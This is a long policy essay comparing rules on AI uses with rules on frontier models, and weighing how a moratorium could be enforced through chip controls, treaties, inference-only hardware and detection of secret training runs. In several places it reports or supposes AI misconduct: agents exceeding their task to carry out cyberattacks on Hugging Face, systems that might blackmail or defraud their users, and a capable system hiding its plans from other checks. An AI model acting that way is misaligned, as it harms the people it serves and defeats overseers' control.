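Governments that disagree about AI in general might still agree to forbid a few uses of it. Amodei ranks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses as the easiest kind of international agreement, and Koonin, who considers a comprehensive treaty futile, proposes three:

- autonomous lethal weapons with no meaningful human control
- AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons
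- AI-enabled attacks on the systems that command and control nuclear weapons

He chose these because the harm could be severe, little benefit would be lost by restricting them, and some authoritarian states might share the democracies' interest in restraint. Etzioni's first rule for applications is also about weapons: "Don't weaponize AI."

Koonin cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, calling it "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". His closest practical model is the screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences. Few people have a good reason to order those sequences, and the order has to pass through a company that can refuse it.

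The model fits only part of what Koonin proposes. Screening works because someone has to order physical material. An AI system for designing toxins is software, and Koonin himself argues that outsiders cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a commercial one. A ban on such systems would be easier to agree on than a moratorium, since fewer people would lose anything, but no easier to verify. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, because a software update could remove the human control that an inspector had seen the day before. The promise not to attack nuclear command systems may be the most likely of the three to hold, because a government that provoked a nuclear war by breaking it would suffer too, although nobody could verify compliance in advance.

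His other proposals are domestic. He would require AI laboratories in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to let a designated government body review the records confidentially. He would also protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attack, fund research into how neural networks work internally, and keep the United States at the frontier. The documentation requirement is a rule for developers, since it would apply before any customer had used a model. So even Koonin would not rely on application rules alone, although he accepts rules on use and rejects limits on development.

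### Motors that start by themselves

Ng compares AI to the electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or electric car that contains one is an application. He argues that motors have so many uses that regulating them separately from those uses makes little sense, whereas a regulator can systematically list the benefits and risks of a blender. He extends the comparison to compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower one suits a powerful blender, but either could drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Similarly, both small and large AI models can give bad medical advice.

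That is a good reason to expect a size limit to miss some dangers, but size is still relevant. Ng concedes that the larger motor can do more damage, and lawmakers sometimes use power as a rough measure of danger. European motorcycle licences, for example, limit the engine power available to younger riders.

The comparison to motors is weaker for AI that acts on its own. A motor only turns when current flows through it, so the designer of a blender decides what its motor will do. The user of an AI agent gives it a goal and lets it choose the steps. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks.

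A model like this is still an input in the sense that companies can build it into products, but those companies no longer fully determine how it behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the properties behind such risks form during training, and that users generally have little ability to detect them. They add that regulating use makes little sense when a system might blackmail or defraud its own user.

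Etzioni's partial answer is to hold whoever owns, operates or built the AI responsible for what it does. Courts already know how to divide fault between an owner and a manufacturer. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* describes a later version of Ng's motor comparison, in which he disagrees with part of this. A motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and holding its manufacturer liable for all of these would limit what anyone could make with motors. His objection is fair if somebody else decided to build the bomb, but much less persuasive if the motor starts by itself, because then the fault lies in the motor.

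Ng is confident partly because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. He illustrated how to reason about human extinction by multiplying three upper estimates for the next hundred years: 1 in 1,000 that a leading system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, 1 in 100 that other AI systems fail to notice and stop it, and 1 in 100 that it gains the means to do so.

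1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The most debatable assumption may be that the later steps stay so unlikely once the first has happened. A system capable of forming such a plan might also be good at hiding it, which would raise the second figure. He supported the first figure by saying that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. The Hugging Face attacks were far from an attempt at extinction, but they are evidence that this knowledge is not enough to make a system comply.

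### Electricity and the Atomic Energy Commission

Lind compares AI to electricity. *How should AI be regulated?* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) describes his thought experiment about a government that set up a Department of Electricity in 1900 and told it to write one code for houses, aeroplanes, telephones, toys and toasters. The job would have been hopelessly complex. Instead, building codes cover wiring and product-safety rules cover toasters. People still die in electrical fires, but Lind thinks this approach has worked better than a single code or no regulation would have.

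Lind contrasts this with nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States gave one body, the Atomic Energy Commission, authority over every use of atomic energy, military or civilian. The commission promoted nuclear power, oversaw weapons work and wrote the safety rules until 1974, when the government split its functions between two successors. Lind writes that many energy analysts blame centralised authority and the bureaucracy it produced for the slow licensing of new power stations. He concludes that both a single agency for all AI and a moratorium would be mistakes.

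The electricity example omits the regulation of electricity before it reaches a toaster. Generating plants need permits, and grid operators have to meet reliability standards. A frontier developer is more like a power station than a toaster, since thousands of products may depend on its model. Lind argues in a later essay that there is no "one" AI. That is true of an X-ray reader and a film recommender that share no code, but much less true of a hospital's tool, a bank's assistant and a programmer's agent that all run on the same model and share its faults.

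Opponents of application rules also use the electricity comparison. Grimm writes that listing AI's future uses today is a bit like predicting the uses of electricity in 1882, when Edison built the world's first power plant, and that detailed rules for each use would therefore be untenable. But regulators did not have to foresee the toaster in 1882, because they could write safety rules for it once people were buying toasters. Grimm's objection applies to a law that tries to list high-risk uses in advance, and much less to agencies that add rules as products appear.

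Nuclear power is also an awkward example for Lind. He lists other causes of its decline, including the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and public fear of radiation, so centralised regulation explains only part of the decline. The United States also had a reason to treat nuclear material differently from electric current, because plutonium is dangerous in storage, before anyone builds it into anything, and a thief may be able to make a bomb from it. If a frontier model can do serious harm before it is part of a product, it needs some supervision at that stage, though not necessarily from an agency that also covers every chatbot and X-ray reader. Lind admits that he would be wrong if AI-enabled machines ever joined a war against humanity, but he treats that prospect as a joke.

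Lind and Ng are right about the many AI systems that do one job inside one product. But their comparisons fail for a model that acts in ways nobody chose, because regulating the product depends on its maker controlling the model inside it.

### The chip inside the missile

In another version of the argument, a government that regulates missiles and cars doesn't need to regulate the computer chips inside them. If the chip that controls a car's brakes fails, the car fails its safety test, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to buy better chips. Perault argues similarly that US law put no burdens on the internet's basic protocols and held people responsible for what they did with websites and email. He adds that lawmakers punish someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but don't create a separate legal regime for how companies make hammers.

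The chip example works poorly for AI because the United States does regulate the most advanced AI chips. A company needs a licence to export them to some countries, even if the buyer says it will only use them to recommend videos. In November 2026, members of Congress were seeking stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues attribute this push to a scandal at Nvidia involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

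American officials regulate the sale of chips because they cannot inspect what a foreign data centre does with them, and the sale is the last point at which they have any power. If they could inspect the use, they might regulate that instead.

A defender of application rules can correctly reply that export controls limit who receives a chip but leave Nvidia free to design and make it. The chip example therefore offers little support for a moratorium on training. It does show that governments will regulate a component directly when they cannot see how it is used and the possible harm is large enough. They also cannot see much of what an open-weight model does after release.

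### Component or weapon

Ng's rule for dangerous cases is to regulate weapons but not motors. To apply this rule to AI, lawmakers must decide whether a model is more like a weapon or a motor. The EU's AI Act treats a model as a component and distinguishes it from an AI system, the complete arrangement that someone can use. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this distinction somewhat artificial and criticises the Act for defining serious incidents only for systems.

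Governments regulate some components directly, so even if a model is a component, that would not settle whether to regulate it. Explosives are used mostly in mining, quarrying and demolition, but Americans need a federal licence or permit to buy them. Researchers study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines, but their laboratories must register with the government to keep the most dangerous ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Koonin admires, covers listed precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons, and inspectors visit factories that make those chemicals for ordinary industry. Koonin's DNA screening also applies to an input, whatever the customer says it is for.

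An attacker who steals explosives or a pathogen may already have most of a weapon, whereas one who steals a motor still has to build nearly all of the bomb. How close an AI model is to a finished weapon depends on the attack. Ng reported in 2023 that most of the biologists he had consulted thought making a biological weapon would be hard even with AI, since the laboratory work remains. On that view, the model is one component, and rules on DNA and pathogens cover more important ones. A cyberattack requires no laboratory work, so an agent that can find and exploit a weakness needs only a computer and a network connection, which makes it much closer to a finished weapon.

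Ng argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can fix the vulnerabilities it helps them find. He allows an exception when one side has much better AI, such as when a state attacks a regional bank. Governments could narrow that gap by giving the bank better defences, which Ng favours, or by restricting who gets the strongest models, which would mean regulating models rather than applications.

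Models are harder to regulate than explosives, because a law can define an explosive by its unchanging chemistry. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that nobody has found a measurable property of models that tracks danger better than training compute, which they consider a poor measure. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. The example supports Ng's horsepower argument, but Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude instead that the companies at the frontier should be regulated.

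### How many firms the rules cover

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts supporters' usual claim that application rules are the lighter option. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes his view that rules based on use often cover far more than rules aimed at a technology. It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that regulators would have to check on everyone's use of everything, which would naturally lead to universal surveillance. Howard makes much the same complaint about licensing AI models.

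Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The table compares it with the developer rules in a federal draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Its account of those rules comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

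| | Texas HB 1709 | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, distributors and users of AI, with an exemption for small businesses | AI companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models |
| What the rules address | Decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services | Catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage |
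| Main duties | Risk management plans and impact assessments | Published safety plans, audits every six months, risk disclosures before release |

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, whereas HB 1709 would have applied to businesses throughout the state. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, though they say the bill exempted small businesses. A larger employer would have faced this problem.

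Ball's newsletter illustrates the point with a fictional dentist who wants help with invoices. Within a minute, a new AI model has automated her paperwork, predicted her patients' future dental needs and designed a pricing system. Some of this could affect what patients pay, so the law requires her to describe the model's purpose and intended uses before she adopts it. She cannot, because she has only just discovered what it can do and must use it to learn more. A bank with a single lending model could easily provide such a description. Ball expects larger firms to respond to the law by centralising decisions about AI and discouraging employees from experimenting.

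Hyperdimensional gives a rough idea of the cost using the Centre for European Policy Studies' estimates for the EU's AI Act, which similar state bills partly copy. The centre estimated that compliance would typically add 5 to 15 per cent to what a company spends on AI, and at most 17 per cent. These are predictions about a different law. The centre also made them before ChatGPT, when most AI systems had one purpose, so the cost could be higher for general-purpose models. Colorado offers some evidence that such laws are hard to put into practice. It passed one in May 2024, and by January 2025 a task force still could not agree on when AI is a "substantial factor" in a decision.

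One reply is that the dentist should stop and check. A reader who commented on Ball's article thought it irresponsible to reorganise a business around a system whose reliability the owner cannot judge, even if an impact assessment is a bad way to prevent this. Application rules also cover more firms because these harms occur at the firms that use the software. A rule that covers ten developers cannot stop another company from rejecting older applicants with a simple program it wrote itself.

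Lawmakers can also choose who has to comply. HB 1709 gave duties to every business that used AI for certain decisions. Under product rules like the FDA's, the company that makes a diagnosis tool has to show that it is safe, so thousands of hospitals and clinics don't each have to do so. Ball's evidence is therefore strongest against laws that regulate each user's decisions, and it is less relevant to Obernolte's pacemaker example. But narrowing a law can weaken it. New York City limited its rules on hiring software to cases where the software effectively makes the final decision, and critics say employers can escape them by having someone glance at the result.

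Ball replied to Hammond by separating rules on use from rules on conduct. Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI, so he would update existing law where necessary rather than list permitted uses. His example of a use rule was the AI Act's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical and safety purposes. OpenAI had just demonstrated that GPT-4o could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, and Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now illegal in European schools. A teacher may lawfully judge a pupil's mood from their face, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing the same. Perault and Lind are asking for something close to Ball's conduct rules, which largely avoids the problem of paperwork. In a comment, someone who appears to be Hammond agreed that conduct rules would be better than Europe's approach, but said they were still broader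 than rules for frontier laboratories and did not answer the case for overseeing those laboratories.

By the summer of 2026, Obernolte supported both kinds of rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would block, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, but leave in place state rules on how people use them. Its safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Companies that train frontier models would have to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties.

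## How supporters would enforce a moratorium

People who think a halt is too hard to enforce usually recommend some kind of regulation instead. David Krueger thinks they have the difficulty backwards, and argues that stopping AI would be easier to enforce than regulating it. By "regulating" he does not mean rules on hospital software. He compares two treaties, one that would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips and one that would let countries go on developing very powerful AI in approved directions. His argument has five steps:

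1. Each country fears that its rival will build very powerful AI first, so a treaty has to assure each government that the other is not doing so in secret.
2. If the treaty permits some development, inspectors have to confirm that no large share of the world's computing power is doing something else.
3. Unless the list of permitted work never changes, rival governments also have to keep agreeing on what to add to it.
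4. Countries that go on developing AI keep their chips and models. One that broke the treaty could become dangerous within days by retraining a model it already had, whereas rebuilding a dismantled supply chain would probably take years.
5. So anyone who expects a halt to be too hard to enforce should expect regulated development to be harder still.

Krueger concludes that "stopping is too hard, so regulate some other way" is not a coherent position. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that enforcement is only one consideration and that someone could accept that regulated development is harder to police but still prefer it because it keeps more of AI's benefits. The commenter also asked why Krueger sets aside the politics of signing a treaty but counts the politics of keeping it. Krueger answered that he imagines being able to choose the policy but not how people behave afterwards.

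The reader is right about coherence. Krueger's ranking could still be correct, but it depends heavily on step 4, which assumes the chips and the factories are gone. Most supporters of a moratorium would let existing models keep running on very many chips. Their inspectors would have to work out what those chips were doing, which is the problem in step 2. The argument also has little bearing on application rules like the FDA's, which one country can enforce without asking its rivals.

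### Why supporters start with chips

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes most of the bottlenecks in this table. The row on mirrors comes from *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint published in English.

| What a frontier AI chip needs | Who supplies it |
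|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
| High-precision mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) alone |
| Advanced logic, the processor itself | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all of it |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC dominates, with no alternative at similar scale or yield |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data fast enough | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) |

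Most companies in the AI chip supply chain are in countries traditionally allied with the United States, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt. ASML's chipmaking machines would be hard to smuggle, since shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The book's supporters think governments could control AI chips with minimal effect on consumer hardware.

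Horowitz and Kahn expect this chokepoint to be temporary, but Fithian told Nautilus that China, which has probably come closest to a complete domestic supply chain, is still some way from having one. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. If China joined a moratorium, inspectors could visit its factories, so the chokepoint matters most for countries that don't join.

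Control over new chips does nothing about the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that wherever someone has enough chips to break an agreement, enforcers must have those chips under control. They sort the measures in eight published proposals according to what each would achieve:

- Monitored data centres do not cheat. Inspectors could work on site, watch tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that it was what the operator claimed. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power.
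- New chips go only to monitored data centres. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its installation. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.
- Nobody keeps a large store of undeclared chips. Intelligence agencies would look for them with satellites, electricity records and informants.

The proposals give most attention to data centres that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect measures for those data centres and for new chips to work with today's supply chain, and think undeclared chips are the most likely point of failure. They assess only technical feasibility, though law, commerce and national sovereignty could stop an agreement before technical problems do. They also leave open what members should do after catching a violation.

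The proposals also differ greatly in what they would forbid. Of the four that limit training compute, one sets the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The frontier run in the earlier example, at about 1.3 × 10^27, would exceed all four limits.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The proposal with the 10^24 limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. It contains draft treaty articles and the reasons for each. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections. In an emergency its director could change the compute limits at once, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

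The limits depend on whether a developer is training a new model or one that already exists:

| Training compute (operations) | New model | Model that existed before the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | Forbidden |
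| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

These are low limits. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train its equal from scratch by the same methods. But most firms that adapt existing models would hardly notice. Suppose the hospital's supplier takes a model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on a billion tokens of discharge notes. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that needs

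6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 operations,

which is less than a twentieth of the amount that requires approval.

To enforce the limits, members would first find their chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could run a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues would not rely on owners to volunteer their chips, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. They also would not monitor only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if those are a small share of the total. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of their visits.

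Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit would make an illegal run on unmonitored chips "infeasibly slow". Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second by the measure in the draft. At that rate, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations but only about ten weeks to reach 10^23. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. The cluster limit would therefore help enforce the ban on large new models much more than the ban on improving old ones.

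The draft treaty would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, such as work on better training algorithms. Otherwise, developers could gradually get dangerous capabilities from permitted amounts of compute. It would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to follow if the United States and China lead, partly because members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Wide membership matters because an American halt alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and even a halt by both countries might gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

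If a member cheated or an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. Each member would promise to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures of this kind against outsiders. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

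Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, a danger that *AI pause will likely backfire* also raises. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That answer is persuasive only if somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence that those people could control.

They also warn that the plan has to start before anyone trains an AI that could, just by being run, cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI development. After that, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training. Since they wrote, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has said that Claude writes most of the code it runs on. A treaty that began in 2027 would probably need stricter rules on running models than the 2025 draft contains, although neither development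 shows that AI development is now largely automatic.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Scher and colleagues' plan would leave its members with data centres full of chips that could train a frontier model if the inspectors left. The October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would gradually replace those chips.

The proposal relies on a difference between running a model and training one. To run a model, a chip passes the input through the model's weights, which stay fixed. Training also requires working backwards from each error to calculate how much each weight contributed, then changing the weights. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for these extra steps. Designers could go further and build the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuit, so that the model could not be retrained. Companies already make chips for single models,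 but few customers want hardware that is out of date when the next model appears. If new models stopped appearing, such chips would be a better investment.

Factories would need time to switch to inference-only chips and make enough of them. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. Until then, governments would have to register the vast majority of the old chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to find because a business that buys $10 million of computers normally reports the purchase to the tax authorities to get the deduction. That reasoning makes sense for companies but not for a secret government project, which would not need a deduction.

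During the changeover, this plan depends on inspectors as much as the November 2025 draft does. Once the old chips were gone, a country that wanted to cheat would first have to make new chips capable of training. This brings the plan closer to Krueger's idea of removing the means altogether. Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

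They think the economy could bear it because businesses would keep the AI they already have, and chipmakers would still have chips to sell. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Investors were more worried about a slowdown. On the Monday after Amodei's essay in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But Joel Brookhart, who covers AI companies at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the newspaper that a pause in developing new models would not cause a "material slowdown", because customers could keep using the current ones.

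Brookhart's comment supports the claim about companies that sell access to AI. It is weaker evidence about chipmakers, because he was not discussing a ban on the chips that Nvidia now sells. Chipmakers would have to design and produce replacements, and they would lose the orders developers now place for training.

Another difficulty is that a model can become more capable after its training ends. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or connecting it to software that lets it act as an agent. With these methods, models trained on less than 10^25 operations can reach frontier-level performance. An inference-only chip would support all of these methods, probably faster and more cheaply than an ordinary chip. Holliday says the chips could run only approved models. That would keep out new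 models but would not limit how much computation an approved model could spend on a problem. A hardwired pause would therefore slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

A government could also order companies to reserve their chips for inference. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause in which American companies would have to spend all their compute on running models for customers. This needs no new hardware or treaty, so it could start much sooner. It would also be easier to reverse, and the paper proposes it only as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

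### Checking what researchers do

A ban on research is harder to police than a ban on large training runs because much of the work happens on a few chips or in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, and the November 2025 draft would leave clusters twice as large unmonitored.

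Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so someone who wants to improve a frontier model eventually has to run a large test, which is easier to notice. Few people have the skills to do this research. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. Most would presumably stop if the work became a crime. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

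He lists 28 ways to check on the rest, many of which governments already use for other purposes. To find secret projects, governments could pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Inspectors could interview researchers and search buildings at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such searches anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. This precedent shows that governments will agree to such inspections, but not that they will carry them out.

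Known AI companies would face closer supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. The auditors would still have to make sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system.

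Some measures on the list could be worse than the problem. Scher includes lie detectors, arguing that a weak signal might prompt a proper investigation, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. He also includes official review of research before publication. In the United States, that would probably face a stronger First Amendment challenge than the one Brookings described for limits on training, because it restricts what people may publish.

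AI could soon do much of the research. Scher's estimate of how many people inspectors would need to watch would then be much less useful, as would criminal penalties meant to deter people. Copies of a capable model are easier to hide than a team of scientists, but people would have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of software.

### When a halt should end

Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force, possibly for decades, until the danger had passed. Signs of that might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods worked for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. These conditions address the reasons for the halt, but it is hard to say exactly when they have been met.

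There is little precedent for writing into a treaty the conditions for ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None specified a point at which the treaty would have succeeded and would end for all members. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends an agreement for good, from a relaxation condition, which only raises the compute limit. A moratorium could end in stages, with the limit rising each time members met a condition.

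Finke judges conditions for ending a moratorium by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily members can verify them, how much control they leave to national governments, and whether they have worked before. These aims conflict. A five-year limit is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when it expires, and companies that expect it to expire can spend the time preparing to race. An expert panel could assess the danger directly, but governments might not accept its judgement, and companies with money at stake would try to influence it.

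He recommends a compromise. The halt would last for a fixed period, and at the start members would create an organisation to work out what would make further development safe. After that period, the limit could be raised only if the organisation's conditions were met. This gives experts time to learn before they write the conditions, but postpones the hardest dispute to a time when companies are eager to resume.

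Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider has just bought enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could use its chips.

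The length of a halt also affects how dangerous its end will be. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a country that secretly resumes development can reach the old frontier in less time than it could have at the start. Inspectors therefore have less warning each year, even if everybody has complied until then. A hardwired pause should reduce this problem, since the new chips would be of little use for training.

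Spare compute could also make progress very fast after a lawful restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that pauses while its compute keeps growing. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard, because the laboratory holds a somewhat dangerous model for an extra year. It then removes 0.201, because faster progress after the pause leaves less time at the more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 adds more hazard than it removes. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises faster than that, even an early pause could increase the total hazard.

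### Who would have to want it

None of these designs explains how to persuade a government that does not want a halt. They assume different amounts of willingness:

| Design | Who has to agree | What it assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger's treaty | The United States and China in his simplified example | He sets aside whether they would sign |
| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Leaders come to see extinction as a real possibility |
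| Hardwired pause of Eichengreen and colleagues | The United States and China, ideally with others | Each wants to pause if it can confirm that the other has |
| Stopgap of the AI Futures Project | The United States | It will restrict its own companies without waiting for China |
| Exit plan of Finke | NATO members and China | They fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s |

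Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, as governments have often done in arms control. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of his plan, but that it might change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says attitudes might shift dramatically as AI transforms the world, and notes that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they cared enough.

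A disaster might create the willingness to enforce a moratorium, but the 2025 draft has to begin before the most dangerous models exist, so waiting for a disaster may be too late. Supporters can also try to reduce how much willingness they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think better verification would help, because inspectors who can see what chips are doing can let harmless work continue. Voters would give up much less under a treaty that keeps today's AI running than under one that dismantles the chip industry.

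The designs also differ in how long governments would have to stay committed. Under the November 2025 draft, a country that changed its mind would still have its training-capable chips and could restart as soon as it expelled the inspectors. Late in a hardwired pause, it would have to manufacture new chips first.

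## Whether forbidden training could be detected

Every design for a moratorium relies on somebody noticing a forbidden training run, which depends on how large the run has to be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. Suppose a developer wants to repeat that run in 100 days on Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 40% of its peak. One chip performs about 3.46 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the developer needs

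(5 × 10^26) / (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 145,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so the Grok 4 run would take nearly 200 MW. Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need only about 1,800 H100s and 2.4 MW, which makes the Grok 4 run about 80 times larger.

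### What outsiders can see

Nearly 200 MW is about a quarter of San Diego's average electricity use, and several AI sites can already draw far more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. Another Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, so the order is uncertain, but all three sites are too large to be mistaken for office blocks.

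Epoch AI's researchers study data centers from outside, using satellite images, permits and company filings. They used the visible cooling equipment and the building plans at Colossus 2 to predict that the finished site would have about 1,390 MW of cooling. The same methods work in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 it lowered its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from 184 MW to 170 MW. The estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the performance of any AI chip in H100s. An error of a tenth would be too small to prevent researchers from telling apart the two runs in the example.

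Judging by the Horinger site, a secret run would also probably be easier to detect if it used Chinese chips, because they need more power for the same computing capacity. The site uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, compared with 1.3 kilowatts for a real H100. Repeating the Grok 4 run on such chips would take roughly 300 MW.

But nobody is hiding these sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of data centres from company announcements, news reports, databases, social media, imagery and earlier research. Secret sites are harder to find, and the difficulty depends mostly on their size.

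Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites, the test is weak evidence of where detection fails.

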